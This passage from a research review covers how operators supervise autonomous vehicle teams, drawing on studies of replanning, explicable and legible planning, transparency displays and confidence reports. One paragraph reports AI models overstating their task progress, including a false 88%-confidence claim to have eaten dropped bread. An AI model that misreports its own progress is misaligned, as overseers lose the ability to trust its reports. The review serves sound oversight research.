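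In one study, 31 people each supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for moving targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The vehicles divided the tasks by auction. Each one bid according to how much a task would add to the value of its plan, and the highest bidder took the task. A vehicle with time to spare searched for new targets, but it planned only four waypoints ahead because planning longer routes took too much computation. It could therefore keep searching nearby and leave a promising area further away unsearched.

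The operator could correct this by adding a search task in the neglected area. She could also compare the current plan with one the software proposed, then accept the new plan, modify it or keep the old one. The display prompted her to compare plans every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session.

The researchers had one person play a "perfectly obedient" operator in 27 further sessions to estimate how the software would have performed without guidance. He accepted every proposed plan, usually within half a second, and never added a search task of his own.

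| Measure | Guided teams compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time that targets were tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

Guidance helped with the task where people could make up for the planner's short horizon. It did not help with tracking, which required fast, precise calculation and which the software already did well.

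The 50% figure also depends on who was included in the comparison. Cummings, How and colleagues used only nine of the 31 people, choosing them because they performed significantly better than the other 22. These nine had looked at new plans when the software prompted them. The result shows how much good guidance can add, but not how much an average operator would add.

The nine still changed about 30% of the plans they saw. The experiment does not show how many of those changes were improvements. Some may have made good plans worse, while others produced gains that outweighed those losses.

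The negative result comes from a different comparison, based on how often people replanned, and includes the participants whom the other paper left out. Operators who ignored the prompts and made the software replan at a rapid rate increased their own workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Repeatedly asking for a new plan may only disrupt the old one, whereas adding a search task gives the planner information it lacks.

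Workload is only part of the explanation, because the obedient operator had nothing to decide and his vehicles also searched more area when the prompts came less often. The researchers think this is because each new plan gave the vehicles tracking and attack tasks, which left them less spare time for searching. This resembles neglect benevolence, except that the vehicles needed the time to search rather than to settle into formation.

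In a follow-up study, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), 29 people used a dial to set the time between prompts anywhere from one second to six minutes. Results for finding and tracking targets were worst in sessions that began with prompts every 30 seconds, even though people could change the setting at once.

The reason for the difference is unclear. On average, people looked at new plans about equally often and were busy for about the same share of the session whatever the starting interval, so neither the number of replans nor the workload can easily explain it. Clare and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the average prompting interval and performance. The first few minutes may have mattered more than the average over the session, or the frequent prompts may have distracted people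 even when they ignored them.

Whether replanning helps also depends on the goal. According to *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. A commander who wanted to stop an attack might accept worse tracking, but one who wanted to know where every boat in the area was would not. Researchers who measured only one of these outcomes could have reported that the same operators helped or that they did harm, depending on which outcome they chose.

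### Interruptions of software agents

People who supervise AI agents that write software also approve and interrupt their work, and the companies that provide the agents can count how often this happens. These counts are only partly relevant to the harbour problem. If experienced users interrupted more often than beginners, they might have become better at spotting faults, or they might have stopped approving each step in advance and started correcting the agent later instead. The counts alone could not distinguish these explanations or show which interruptions were mistaken. Unlike an operator at sea, though, a programmer can save the project at the moment she interrupts, let a copy of the agent carry on, and compare the two results. If researchers did this for a random sample of interruptions, they could directly estimate how often interruptions stop work that would have turned out well.

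## Training teams to behave in ways people recognise

Operators might make fewer mistaken interruptions if a team's correct behaviour looked more like what a person would do. Lange and colleagues suggested in 2012 that people probably find it easier to trust agents that behave in a humanlike way, and added that somebody should test this. In their 2013 paper, they wrote only that this "may be the case".

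The harbour operator needed to tell a sound manoeuvre from a fault. Even if the hypothesis is right, an operator can come to trust a team more without getting any better at that.

### FALCONET

Engineers can produce humanlike behaviour by interviewing experts and turning their answers into rules, but this takes a long time. FALCONET, which Gary Stein developed in a 2009 doctoral thesis, learns the behaviour from demonstrations instead:

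1. A person performs the task from many different starting points, and the software records what the person does in each situation.
2. A search procedure trains neural networks on these recordings. It scores each network on how closely its decisions match the person's.
3. The networks then practise the task without the person, and the score now measures how well they perform it.

In FALCONET, a network learns to copy a person before it practises, so practice starts from a policy that already resembles a person's. Practice covers situations the person never demonstrated, where a network that only copies may do badly. Without copying first, the network may pick up habits such as driving backwards.

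Stein and Gonzalez (2015), in *Building and Improving Tactical Agents in Real Time through a Haptic-Based Interface*, describe three simulated tasks from this line of research: chasing a faster opponent, herding 16 sheep into a pen, and driving a car for 60 seconds around a two-lane loop with other traffic. The driving score rewards laps in the proper lane. Penalties for tailgating, holding up traffic and turning too close to oncoming cars could together reduce the score by no more than one lap, out of a possible five. An agent trained only to maximise this score could therefore tailgate for the whole run and lose little, whereas one that began by copying a considerate driver might never start tailgating.

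According to Lange and colleagues, agents trained with FALCONET performed as well as or better than agents trained by practice alone, and still behaved in humanlike ways. The FALCONET agents' quirks came from their trainers. Agents that learned from different people behaved slightly differently, and observers could interpret the differences. When an agent has learned a habit from its trainer, an operator can ask why a person would do that, but the question is little help when the habit comes from a gap in the scoring.

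These results cover performance and style, not whether operators trusted the agents or interrupted them less. Each of the three tasks had a single agent to control, so one person could demonstrate it, but no helmsman can demonstrate how six boats should combine faint radar returns. The policy also learns through practice whatever the demonstrations left out, so it may be least humanlike in rare situations, which operators are also least likely to have seen.

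Stein and Gonzalez tested a further stage in which a person coaches the agent. The coach holds a joystick that moves as the agent steers. When the coach sees a mistake, he presses a button and pushes the joystick the other way, and the harder he pushes, the larger the agent's penalty. Coaching produced good agents in some cases but failed to build or improve agents in others. Like other methods that learn from interruptions, it depends on the coach being right.

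### Choosing among evolving search patterns

Robert Gutzwiller and John Reeder, who co-wrote the Navy papers, later tested another way to involve people called interactive machine learning, in which a person gives feedback while the software is still learning. They applied it to neuroevolution, the family of methods that includes HyperNEAT. The software produces several candidate behaviours, a person selects some of them, and the search continues from those. Ordinary neuroevolution selects them using only a score.

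Gutzwiller and Reeder (2017), in *Human interactive machine learning for trust in teams of autonomous robots*, compared plans for searching an area made with interactive machine learning against plans from a non-interactive method. People chose the interactive plans over the others but trusted them slightly less. They could tell the two kinds of plan apart with high accuracy.

In *Dancing With Algorithms*, Gutzwiller and Reeder (2021) had participants judge and select search behaviours as the behaviours evolved, with either a little interaction or a lot. They measured trust, preference and whether people could recognise the behaviours and distinguish them from others. This time people both preferred and trusted the interactive behaviours more than the non-interactive ones, and could again recognise them. The interactive behaviours performed nearly as well as those from machine learning alone.

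The two studies agree about preference but not about trust. Involving people may even reduce trust. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that people who gave feedback trusted a system less and thought it less accurate. This may be because correcting a system draws people's attention to its errors, whereas choosing among search patterns directs it to the good ones.

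An operator can recognise a behaviour she helped to shape without knowing whether it is correct. Suppose the harbour operator had spent a week selecting patrol patterns and could recognise their style at a glance. If a false satellite signal moved the whole patrol half a mile south, the boats would still sweep in the style she chose, so she would recognise it and relax. If the boats then responded well to a two-sided attack with a pattern she had never selected, she might think it was a fault. Recognising the style would help her only if faults usually changed it and correct behaviour usually did not.

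A study could test this by adding faults to some of the patterns a person had shaped, mixing them with correct patterns the person had not shaped, and asking the person which ones to stop. It should also include operators who took no part in the training, since the person on watch will often not be the one who chose the patterns.

### Planning around the operator's expectations

FALCONET and interactive learning shape a policy before the mission. A planner can also take the operator into account each time it chooses what to do. Explicable behaviour is behaviour close to what the observer expects, given the observer's own picture of the team. A planner can aim for it by choosing the plan with the lowest total of

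task cost + w × distance from the expected plan

where the weight w sets how much the planner will give up to avoid surprising the observer. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, define an explicable plan in almost this way, but simply add the two terms without a separate weight.

Suppose a boat has to go from the harbour mouth to the eastern edge. The operator expects it to follow the channel past buoy A and buoy B, which takes 14 minutes. The boat could also cut straight across from buoy A, which takes 10. One distance Kulkarni and colleagues use is the share of actions that the two plans do not have in common. The channel route has three legs and the short cut has two. They share only the leg to buoy A, which is one of four different legs, so the distance is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

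| Route | Minutes | Distance from expected plan | Total if w = 2 | Total if w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 10 | 0.75 | 11.5 | 16 |
| Channel | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The boat keeps to the channel once w is above about 5.3. With w at 8, it will take the short cut only if that saves more than six minutes, for example because a ship is blocking the channel. An operator who sees the boat leave the channel can then infer that it has either a fault or a strong reason to leave.

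To use this method, engineers need a model of what the observer expects. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a standard assumption that people expect the robot to follow one of the plans that would be best if their understanding of the robot were correct. The planner then measures how far a candidate plan is from the nearest of those plans.

Kulkarni and colleagues built such a model for a simulated self-driving car. Twenty licensed drivers answered eight questions about how the car should behave. All 20 expected it to signal before changing lanes, but they disagreed on two other questions, so the researchers left those out of the model. The drivers also watched the car carry out plans and marked each action as explicable or not. The researchers used these marks to train software that predicts what share of a plan's actions people will find explicable, based on how much the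 plan differs from the expected one.

The planner then searched for the plan with the best predicted score within a cost limit. It could not stop at the first good plan or judge a plan by its first few actions, because a single late action can spoil the whole plan. For example, a car that turns left, parks and then switches on its indicator looks sensible until the last step.

Ten people rated the explicable plans higher than the lowest-cost plans in all 13 new driving problems. The explicable plans had a higher cost in seven problems and the same cost in the other six, so some recognisable behaviour adds no cost. To change lanes, for example, the car has to indicate and move across anyway, and it only has to do them in the right order. The researchers had set a high cost limit, which left the planner free to choose higher-cost plans in the other seven problems. A lower limit would have avoided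 some of the extra cost but might have made the plans less explicable.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tested a real delivery robot whose most efficient plan was to carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray. People gave higher ratings to plans that delivered them separately, even though these required more trips. Since the drink could tip over onto the device, people's expectations may have reflected a real risk that the robot's planning criteria left out. If so, explicable planning would make the robot's behaviour better, as well as closer to what people expect.

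In the harbour, it could have done the opposite. The operator expected parallel lanes, so any plan that sent four boats east would have scored as unfamiliar. With a large enough weight, the planner would have kept the boats in their lanes, and the skiffs would have come through without any interruption from the operator. The result would have been the same mistake, with no strange manoeuvre to investigate afterwards.

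### Legible motion

An operator who knows where a boat is going can check whether it is taking the route she would expect, while one who doesn't know may try to work out the destination from its movements. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer infer the goal. Predictability is the motion equivalent of explicability. Their experiments confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict.

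Suppose a boat has to investigate one of two radar returns, which are 2,000 metres ahead and 400 metres apart. It starts midway between them, and the operator doesn't know which one it has chosen. If it heads straight for the return on the right, its course is only 6 degrees to the right of centre, so she may not be able to tell for some time. If it first swings out to a point 400 metres right of centre at the halfway mark, it starts 22 degrees off centre and she can tell much sooner. The detour adds about 4% to the distance. It is more legible because it reveals the destination sooner, but less predictable because an operator who already knew the destination might wonder why the boat wasn't heading straight there.

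Exaggeration also helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) restricted how far a robot could depart from the expected path. People were better at identifying the robot's goal when it stayed within the limit, but motion beyond it confused them and made them less confident that they knew the goal. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that legible and predictable motion improved performance, trust and comfort in a task where people worked alongside a robot.

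The harbour operator could already see four boats gathering near the eastern edge. More legible motion might have made their shared destination obvious earlier, which would have been evidence against a compass fault. But she could not have learned from it why they were going there or whether they should, because boats can also move legibly towards the wrong place.

### Partners in a card game

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They build five piles in order, for a maximum score of 25. They can communicate only through a limited number of hints about a card's colour or number, so a player has to work out why the partner made each move, much as an operator has to interpret a boat's movements.

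Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games with each of two software partners, without telling them which was which. SmartBot followed rules written by a programmer. Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning, with a method designed to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The researchers expected people to prefer Other-Play and score higher with it.

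Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They also trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed. One of them had scored 70 points in three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

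One player complained that Other-Play ignored his hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Software that trains with copies of itself can develop private conventions, and Other-Play's training did not always prevent this. Some versions used a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card, a convention that a person would need many games to discover. Boats that train only with one another could develop equally obscure signals.

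The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play lower than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising typical situations, which is hard to do with an unpredictable partner. Experience made people more patient with a robot in the simulated tunnels described earlier, but it may make them less patient with a team that breaks the conventions they know. A commander therefore cannot assume that expert operators will interrupt an adaptive team less often than novices.

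In a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played with two of eight agents. Some learned agents got higher ratings than the rule-based ones, which showed that people don't dislike learned partners in general. These learned agents were trained with off-belief learning, which starts from an agent that acts only on what the game reveals and does not read hidden meanings into its partner's moves. Avoiding private codes may therefore make a team easier to work with, even if the team doesn't copy people.

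The score that people achieved with an agent was only weakly correlated with how they rated it. The correlation was 0.20 when an agent that moved at random was left out, so scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Agents that more often discarded a card they knew they could play got lower ratings, but that correlation was no stronger.

Participants could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. When they pressed it after the partner played a card, 43% of those moves were plays that the partner should have known would fail. When they pressed it after a discard, only 13% of the discarded cards were ones the partner should have known it could play. The remaining moves may have been poor for other reasons, but some may have been good moves that people did not understand. The button had no effect on the game, so button presses are only a rough guide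 to when an operator would interrupt.

The human in these games was a player, not a supervisor. More recent research also focuses on how players perceive their partners. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), for example, used Hanabi games with 94 people to help develop questionnaires about cooperation. A study of operators would need to record whether they stopped a correct move and how stopping it affected the score.

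*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes a Hanabi agent that, like FALCONET, combined imitation and practice. It first learned to mimic its developer's decisions, then practised with a software copy of the developer and explored variations that scored higher. Its final style complemented the developer's instead of duplicating it. An operator may likewise find a team easier to work with if it trained with a model of how she responds, though the model would have to fit whoever is on watch.

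### Collision warnings that pilots will accept

Aviation engineers have included user acceptance in the design of a safety system. Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS has substantially reduced the risk of mid-air collisions. But Castle (2014), in *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview*, a briefing for the US Federal Aviation Administration, notes that TCAS also gives alerts during many normal, safe operations. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, add that the system's logic is hard to modify.

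Its successor, ACAS X, balances safety against disruption. It estimates how an encounter may develop, including how the pilot may respond. Castle told the Flight Safety Foundation that a system could in theory prevent every collision by alerting pilots constantly and well in advance, but that it also has to suit everyday flying.

As a simplified example, suppose an alert would reduce the chance of a collision from 0.3% to 0.1%, and the designers give a collision a penalty of 10,000. Without an alert, the expected penalty is 30. With one, it is 10 plus the penalty for disturbing the crew. The system gives the alert if that penalty is 10, which makes the total 20, but not if it is 30, which makes the total 40. Designers can change the penalty and see how the numbers of collisions and alerts change over many simulated encounters.

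ACAS X improved both safety and suitability. In studies comparing it with the current version of TCAS, it reduced the risk of collision by 59% and unnecessary disruptive alerts by 25%. It used better models of the encounter, so it needed fewer alerts to prevent the same collision.

Developers could use the same approach for an adaptive team by penalising behaviour that surprises the operator and testing different penalties in simulation. But the harbour patrol is a harder case and only partly comparable, because its operators dislike some manoeuvres that are correct. Pilots had good reason to dislike alerts during safe operations, so removing those alerts improved the system's behaviour and also made it more acceptable.

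### When familiar behaviour costs too much

How much performance a team gives up depends on whether a familiar solution is nearly as good as the best one. FALCONET's agents lost nothing compared with practice alone, and the interactive search patterns lost little. People could already do or judge those tasks reasonably well. Siu and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers train out moves that only look bad, or explain them to the human partner beforehand. They give AlphaGo's 37th move as an example. AlphaGo would probably not have played that move if DeepMind had trained it to avoid moves that professionals would call mistakes.

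Familiar behaviour may also help an enemy, because if an operator can always predict what a patrol will do, a watching skiff crew may be able to predict it too. A team could reduce this risk by choosing at random among several patterns the operator knows. With four equally likely patterns, the operator would recognise whichever one the team chose, but an enemy who also knew all four would guess the next one correctly only a quarter of the time. This works only if all four suit the situation.

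Unfamiliar behaviour can also be useful to an enemy. Siu and colleagues warn that an adversary could use their findings about people's preferences to produce capable agents that users reject. At sea, an enemy crew that knew the operator always recalled boats from the east might send a decoy there, wait for the recall and then follow the decoy in.

Training's effect on faults is harder to predict. In the earlier worked example, 950 of 1,000 unfamiliar episodes were correct and 50 were faults, and 88% of the operator's interruptions were mistaken. Suppose training makes 760 of the correct episodes look routine, so she no longer considers stopping them. If she still stops 30% of the other 190 and 80% of the faults, she makes 57 mistaken interruptions and 40 justified ones. The share of mistaken interruptions falls to 59% because an unfamiliar manoeuvre is now much more likely to be a fault.

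That calculation assumes that all the faults still look strange after the training. But a planner that rewards boats for staying close to the expected route may keep a boat in its lane after its radar has failed. If half of the 50 faults now look routine, the operator misses those 25 and 5 of the others, for a total of 30 instead of 10. She also makes 228 fewer mistaken interruptions, so the training is worthwhile only if a missed fault is less than about 11 times as harmful as a mistaken interruption. Engineers could estimate how many faults would look routine by disabling sensors in simulated patrols, before and after the training, and asking operators which boats they would stop.

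## Displays, explanations and practice that help operators judge

A team can keep its unfamiliar tactics if its operator gets better at judging them. The harbour operator didn't know that four boats had picked up faint radar returns that night, which a display could have shown her. She may also not have known that the boats combine faint returns and leave their lanes when several agree. She could hardly learn that from a display during a patrol, so she would have to learn it beforehand.

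A good aid reduces mistaken interruptions without increasing missed faults, which studies that measure only trust or agreement can't show.

### Plans, reasons and uncertainty

Researchers call a system transparent if its operator can see what it is doing and why. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes a model with three levels of information, which would look like this in the harbour:

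- **Level 1, plans:** Four boats are heading for the eastern edge.
- **Level 2, reasons:** Their faint radar returns point to the same place.
- **Level 3, predictions and uncertainty:** The boats should be able to identify the contact in ten minutes, but it may be driftwood.

The predictive display that helped people guide a swarm despite delays belongs to the third level.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested these levels with people who directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Everyone completed eight missions at each level. In three of the eight, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

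| Display | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | About 76% | About 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

These rates come from Bhaskara's review, with the first row calculated from the gains it reports for the second. Rejecting a correct plan is like interrupting by mistake, and accepting a wrong plan is like missing a fault. Both errors became rarer as the display showed more. The rates imply that d′, which measures how well people tell correct plans from wrong ones, rose from about 0.8 to 2.1. Decision time and workload did not increase.

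This is the most encouraging result for better displays, but the task suited the participants. They knew the facts that made a plan wrong, so they could see what was missing from the agent's reasons. In the harbour, only the boats had the relevant information. The participants also judged each plan before any vehicle moved, while the operator had to judge boats that were already leaving their lanes.

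### When explanations win agreement for wrong behaviour

An explanation can also make a wrong action more convincing. If a false satellite signal shifted the boats' calculated positions, their radar returns might still appear to agree, and the software would display the same reason for going east as it would if the positions were correct.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found some evidence for this concern. In their experiment, 131 students chose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. A basic display showed how much weight the software gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. A fuller display added charts showing how the software had calculated each vehicle's scores. When the advice was wrong, the charts contained a mistake that students could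 find by checking them against the map. For example, the charts might leave out rain on a vehicle's route.

Among the 64 students who received no other aid, the fuller display raised acceptance of correct advice from 85% to 91%, but rejection of wrong advice barely changed, from 72% to 73%. The students got better at telling good advice from bad (d′ rose from 1.79 to 2.18), but they also agreed more readily. Under the bell-curve model, they would have rejected about six percentage points more of the wrong advice if their threshold for agreeing had stayed the same.

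Agreeing more often was reasonable in this task because most of the advice was right and the two kinds of mistake were about equally bad for the students. Their new threshold would suit an operator for whom accepting wrong advice was only about a quarter more harmful than rejecting correct advice. An operator for whom missing a fault was nine times as harmful as interrupting correct behaviour would need to be much more suspicious.

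Other experiments with similar tasks support the same conclusion. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues pooled six of them in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) and found that fuller displays made people accept more correct advice and more inclined to agree, but did not make them reject more wrong advice. In a 2021 experiment they cite, by Bhaskara and others, a fuller display made people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse at telling good advice from bad.

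Mercado's participants may have done better because their display highlighted what was uncertain. The errors were also easier to find. An operator who knows that the commander wants the port closed can quickly see that a plan ignores this, but she has to repeat part of a calculation to find an error in it. Designers could therefore give reasons an operator can check against what she already knows. In the harbour, the display could plot the four radar returns on her own map, beside the boats' positions according to the harbour radar.

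A display could also show the evidence without the software's recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students on a similar task. Without a recommendation, people were better at noticing when the information on the display was wrong, but they chose the right vehicle less often and took longer. The extra information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it. Leaving out the recommendation may therefore help operators notice faults but lead to worse decisions overall.

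### Confidence and proficiency reports

Operators could save effort if the team signalled when to check its work. The other 67 students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the software was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident in each recommendation. These reports changed how readily the students accepted advice but not how well they told good advice from bad, and their decisions did not improve overall. When the software was highly confident, they accepted 91% of the correct advice but rejected only 64% of the wrong advice. When it was somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of the correct advice and rejected 74% of the wrong advice.

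Some operators reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that is right. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pilots commonly did this when dealing with ice on an aircraft. An adaptive team's confidence will often be low in a new situation, so an operator with this habit would interrupt useful new behaviour.

A system can also rate its chances before it starts. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, had 155 people guide a simulated robot across a grid where a single crater would end the task. They could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort. In one condition, the software worked out its rating as follows:

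1. It simulated the robot's drive to the goal 100 times.
2. It compared the good outcomes with the bad ones.
3. It converted the result into one of five ratings, from "very bad" to "very good", and showed it to the person before the robot set off.

People had significantly fewer failures when they saw these ratings than when they saw none, but more of them aborted the task. An aborted task can't end with the robot in a crater, so some of the improvement may have come from people giving up on tasks the robot would have completed. To count the mistaken interruptions, the researchers would have had to let the robot finish the aborted tasks in simulation.

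The ratings came from simulations on the same map the robot then drove across. A boat that misjudged its position would simulate the wrong route, and could rate its chances as very good while heading for rocks. A rating made before departure also can't reflect a sensor failure an hour later, so a long mission needs new reports throughout.

AI models are not yet good at reporting their own progress. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that process images and text on 100 simulated household tasks each, and sometimes made an action fail without an error message. In the later part of a task, the models overestimated their progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. In one case, the simulated body dropped a piece of bread. The model concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was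 visible on the floor.

The confidence figures were too high, but for all eight models they tended to be higher for correct reports than for wrong ones, though sometimes only very slightly. An operator could use unusually low confidence as a reason to look more closely, without treating 88% as a true probability. Household tasks are very different from a harbour patrol, but in either setting a system that misreads its situation will usually misreport it too, as the dropped bread illustrates.

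### Letting operators set the planner's priorities

An operator may understand a team better if she has set its priorities. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues had 30 people supervise a simulated team much like the one in the MIT replanning experiments. The planning software scored each plan on five goals: covering the area, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. One group had fixed priorities, the second could select one goal at a time, and the third could select any combination of goals.

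Selected goals counted fully, and the others counted for almost nothing. Suppose the harbour software scores two plans from 0 to 1 on coverage and tracking. Staying in the lanes scores 0.9 for coverage and 0.1 for tracking, while going east scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the operator selects only coverage, the boats stay in their lanes. If she selects both goals, the scores add up to 1.4 for going east and 1.0 for staying, so the boats go east. She would already have an explanation for why they left their lanes, because she chose the goals herself.

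People who could combine goals kept better track of the mission, had more spare attention and changed the priorities less often. They also rated their own performance and confidence highest. But the three groups did equally well at searching for, finding, tracking and destroying targets. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study in which six people gave their highest ratings to the display that let them control the planner's priorities most. The best plans, judged by target value and mission time, came from a display without that control. The participants had also considered other things, such as risk, so their plans may have been better by their own standards.

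The 2012 experiment used vehicles with perfect sensors, so it can't show whether the better-informed people would have caught more faults. An operator who has selected tracking may be quicker to assume that any strange movement is an attempt to track something.

### Correcting the operator's picture of the team

A full explanation of a plan may contain hundreds of facts, most of which the operator already knows or doesn't need. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes model reconciliation, in which the software looks for the smallest correction to the operator's mental model that would make its plan look right to her. It also covers explicable planning, which instead changes the team's behaviour to fit what she already expects.

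The software needs its own model of the situation and an estimate of the operator's. It lists the differences between the two and tries each correction alone. If none is enough, it tries pairs, then groups of three. Suppose the models in the harbour case differ in five ways, two of which are that the operator doesn't know that four boats have faint returns or that the boats can combine the returns.

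| What the software tells the operator | Value she sees in staying | Value she sees in going east |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2 |
| Four boats have faint returns | 10 | 5 |
| Boats can combine faint returns | 10 | 2 |
| Both facts | 10 | 14 |

The operator would send the boats east herself if she knew both facts, but not if she knew only one. If she knew only about the returns, she would think each was too weak to act on. If she knew only that boats can combine returns, she would have no reason to think there were any returns to combine. To find this explanation, the software has to check at most 5 single corrections and 10 pairs, and it can leave the other three differences out of it.

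The method finds what would make the plan look right to the operator, but she wants to know whether it is right. Suppose one of the other three differences is that a storm has just washed driftwood into the eastern approach. Learning this might change her mind again, but the smallest explanation leaves it out. Researchers therefore also look for explanations, usually longer, that would still hold if she learned everything else in the software's model. If that model is wrong where hers is right, even these explanations would replace her accurate picture with a false one.

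The software must also keep estimating what the operator believes, which is difficult. If she heard about the returns over the radio, the software may waste her time by telling her again. If it wrongly assumes that she already knows how the boats combine returns, it will leave out half the explanation.

### Explaining a surprise before it happens

The timing of an explanation matters as well as its content. In *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, Gervasio, Myers and colleagues recall watching software agents they were developing for a project on autonomous teams. When an agent suddenly turned away from its destination, their first thought was almost always that something had gone wrong. On checking, they found that the agent had a good reason, such as a more urgent task. Even the agents' developers made much the same mistake as the harbour operator.

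They propose that a system explain itself when it is about to violate an expectation. Their seven triggers include an action that differs from past behaviour, a change of plan, an indirect route and a decision based on information the operator lacks. The harbour manoeuvre would meet at least three of these. The software doesn't need a detailed model of the operator, because it uses general expectations, such as that a vehicle will keep heading towards its current target. An early message also gives the operator time to change the plan, for example by sending two boats east instead of four.

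Gervasio and colleagues tried the idea on four people who had to work out what a group of firefighting drones was doing. All four found the early explanations useful, but the study was very small and gave no results on mistaken interruptions or missed faults.

Early messages about changes of plan could reduce both errors, because many faults would occur without a message. A broken compass, for example, can take a boat out of its lane without any change of plan for its software to announce. Suppose the team announces 90% of the 950 correct episodes in the earlier worked example and 20% of the 50 faults.

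| | Announced | Not announced |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct behaviour** | 855 | 95 |
| **Fault** | 10 | 40 |

If the operator interrupts only what the team has not announced, she makes 95 mistaken interruptions and misses 10 faults. In the original example she also missed 10 faults but made 285 mistaken interruptions, so the messages would prevent two thirds of these without causing her to miss more faults.

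The result depends on how many faults come with a plausible message. A shared software error could send four boats to the wrong place and also produce a reason for going there. If 80% of faults came with such a message, the operator would miss 40 of them. If a missed fault is nine times as harmful as a mistaken interruption, relying on the messages would do more harm than working without them once more than about 62% of faults came with one. Engineers could use simulated patrols to measure the share of faults that do.

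### How much an operator can take in

An adaptive team may surprise its operator often, so it would also send her many explanations. If each of six boats sends one message a minute and she needs eight seconds to read each one, she spends 48 seconds of every minute reading. With eight boats she would need 64 seconds a minute, and could not keep up even if she did nothing else.

The US Air Force has the same concern about its uncrewed jets. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the service's acquisition office, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that operators already face "a massive cognitive load". He warned that once the aircraft and their sensors are all connected, "we risk drowning people in the data", as Trevithick reports. Cropsey compared a good control system to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. He said designers still have work to do if a decision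 isn't largely intuitive for someone in the middle of a fight.

His warning does not necessarily conflict with the experiments in which fuller displays added no workload, because people in those experiments usually had one recommendation to consider at a time and were not under fire. Even under those conditions, extra information sometimes did harm. Bhaskara describes an experiment in which software recommended route changes to people guiding a convoy. When it gave a short reason, such as dense fog in the area, they accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When it also gave the age of the fog report, most of that benefit disappeared.

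Letting operators choose how much to see did not make their decisions more accurate than a display that never changed, in two experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues ran in 2025. People could open a fuller display whenever they wanted, and they did so on 41% of missions, mostly ones they found difficult. They did not open it more often when a mistake would cost them more money, so a commander can't assume that an operator will look for more information when the stakes are high.

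A display that hides too much could leave an operator with a simple map and no radar returns, as happened to the harbour operator. A phone can hide its complexity because its user rarely has to decide whether it is working correctly, but an operator has to decide that about a team. Designers can keep the screen simple more safely if the operator already knows the team's usual tactics, because a short message such as "four matching returns, east" is then enough.

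### Practice before the mission

Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thinks simulators are the best place for pilots to learn to use uncrewed jets, because they can run many more trials there than in the air. He described pilots in simulated cockpits fighting together against simulated threats (Defense News, 2026). In the simulations so far, he said, the side with the uncrewed jets has been winning easily without losing a crewed fighter. He worried that the Air Force might use early setbacks in live exercises as an excuse to pull back.

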